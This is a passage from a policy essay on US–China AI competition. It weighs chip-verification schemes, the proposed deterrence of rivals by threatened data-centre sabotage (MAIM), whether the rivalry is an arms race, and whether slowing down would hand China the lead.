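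This method could fail in two ways. If better programming allowed the same run on 1,100 chips instead of 10,000, inspectors would have to check about 2,700 chips to have the same chance of success. Inspectors also could not sample chips they did not know about. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. If the United States cannot fully track chips it is trying to keep out of China, other countries would have reason to doubt an international register.

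Other researchers want to combine several verification methods so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) include security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Some of this technology still needs development and testing against determined cheats, which may take years.

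Better verification may also not be enough if governments think the prize is enormous. In the earlier numerical example of Coe and Vaynman's model, with a 50% chance of detection, a deal required a surplus of 3.4 when the gain from successful cheating was 30. If that gain is 100, the required surplus rises to about 16, and even perfect detection lowers it only to about 9. If both governments believe, as Trump remarked, that the winner of the AI race "wins", they would need a much larger benefit from restraint as well as good inspectors.

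### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that if one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. Rivals could spy on it, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, they argue, no state would try to gain such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack.

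The idea is attractive because it requires neither trust nor inspectors on foreign soil. Data centres are also large, vulnerable and hard to hide. Under the proposal, governments would make the threat more stable, for example by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in an important respect. A nuclear attack is easy to observe, but MAIM is meant to stop a rival from advancing too far, and nobody has defined how far is too far. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, raises related doubts about whether a state could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or rely on sabotage to stop it.

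Sabotage that destroys little may also encourage attacks. In Powell's model of preventive war, a declining state that expects war to destroy a fifth of the prize fights only if power is about to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If sabotage destroys a twentieth, a shift of about 5 points is enough. The comparison is imperfect because sabotage delays a rival without settling the dispute for good. A state might therefore have to repeat it, and each attack could start a larger conflict.

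A defender of MAIM could answer that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should discuss limits on it beforehand. That is a good reason to include sabotage in the US–China dialogue, but a weaker reason to rely on it. Wang sounded less confident about the technology in November 2026, when he published an essay warning that people might lose control of it.

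### Is this an arms race at all?

Many researchers dislike the phrase "AI arms race". They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than battleships, and that most spending on it comes from companies that expect customers to pay. A Chinese advance in medicine does not make Americans less safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race by the usual definition.

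The phrase can also do harm, because if officials think they are in a race that only one country can win, they will see less value in safety and more danger in talks. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one government considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another. In terms of the 2013 model, talk of a race can increase e and so make a real race more dangerous.

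These objections are right about most uses of AI but less convincing about the most advanced models, which can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems and which both governments want to control. The American and Chinese restrictions on chips and minerals are also partly responses to each other. Even Scharre thought that states might neglect safety for fear of falling behind. That can happen without large military budgets. The competition may be best described as a commercial race that includes a security dilemma.

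### Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

Bessent argues against slowing down. He says that the United States is ahead, that people are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he saw no conflict between this position and an agreement on human control. A related argument concerns values as well as safety. If somebody is going to build a system that could change the balance of power, people who trust one government more than the other will want that government to have it first.

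The argument is strongest against a long unilateral pause. A leader that is six months ahead and stops for a year will probably lose its lead, and the new leader may be no more careful. The argument is weaker against a short pause. In the 2013 model, a larger lead makes the leader safer only because the leader uses some of it to take precautions, so a government that never slows down gets no safety from being ahead.

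The same model gives some support for chip restrictions, since they may widen the lead, but they may also increase enmity. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so the chance of disaster was 60%. If restrictions raise the lead to 0.25 and leave enmity unchanged, the chance falls to 50%. If they also raise enmity to 0.7, the chance instead rises to about 64%.

A leader could instead offer a rival something in return for not racing. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This resembles the bargain under which many countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with nuclear power. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. McGuire describes China as behind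 but close enough to believe it can catch up. That might put the gap in the right range, but nobody can measure it well enough to be sure.

For now, the United States is trying to keep China behind instead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. But the restrictions have also given Chinese companies a stronger reason to do without American chips. Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If these companies succeed, the United States will have less to offer China in a later bargain and less to threaten it with.
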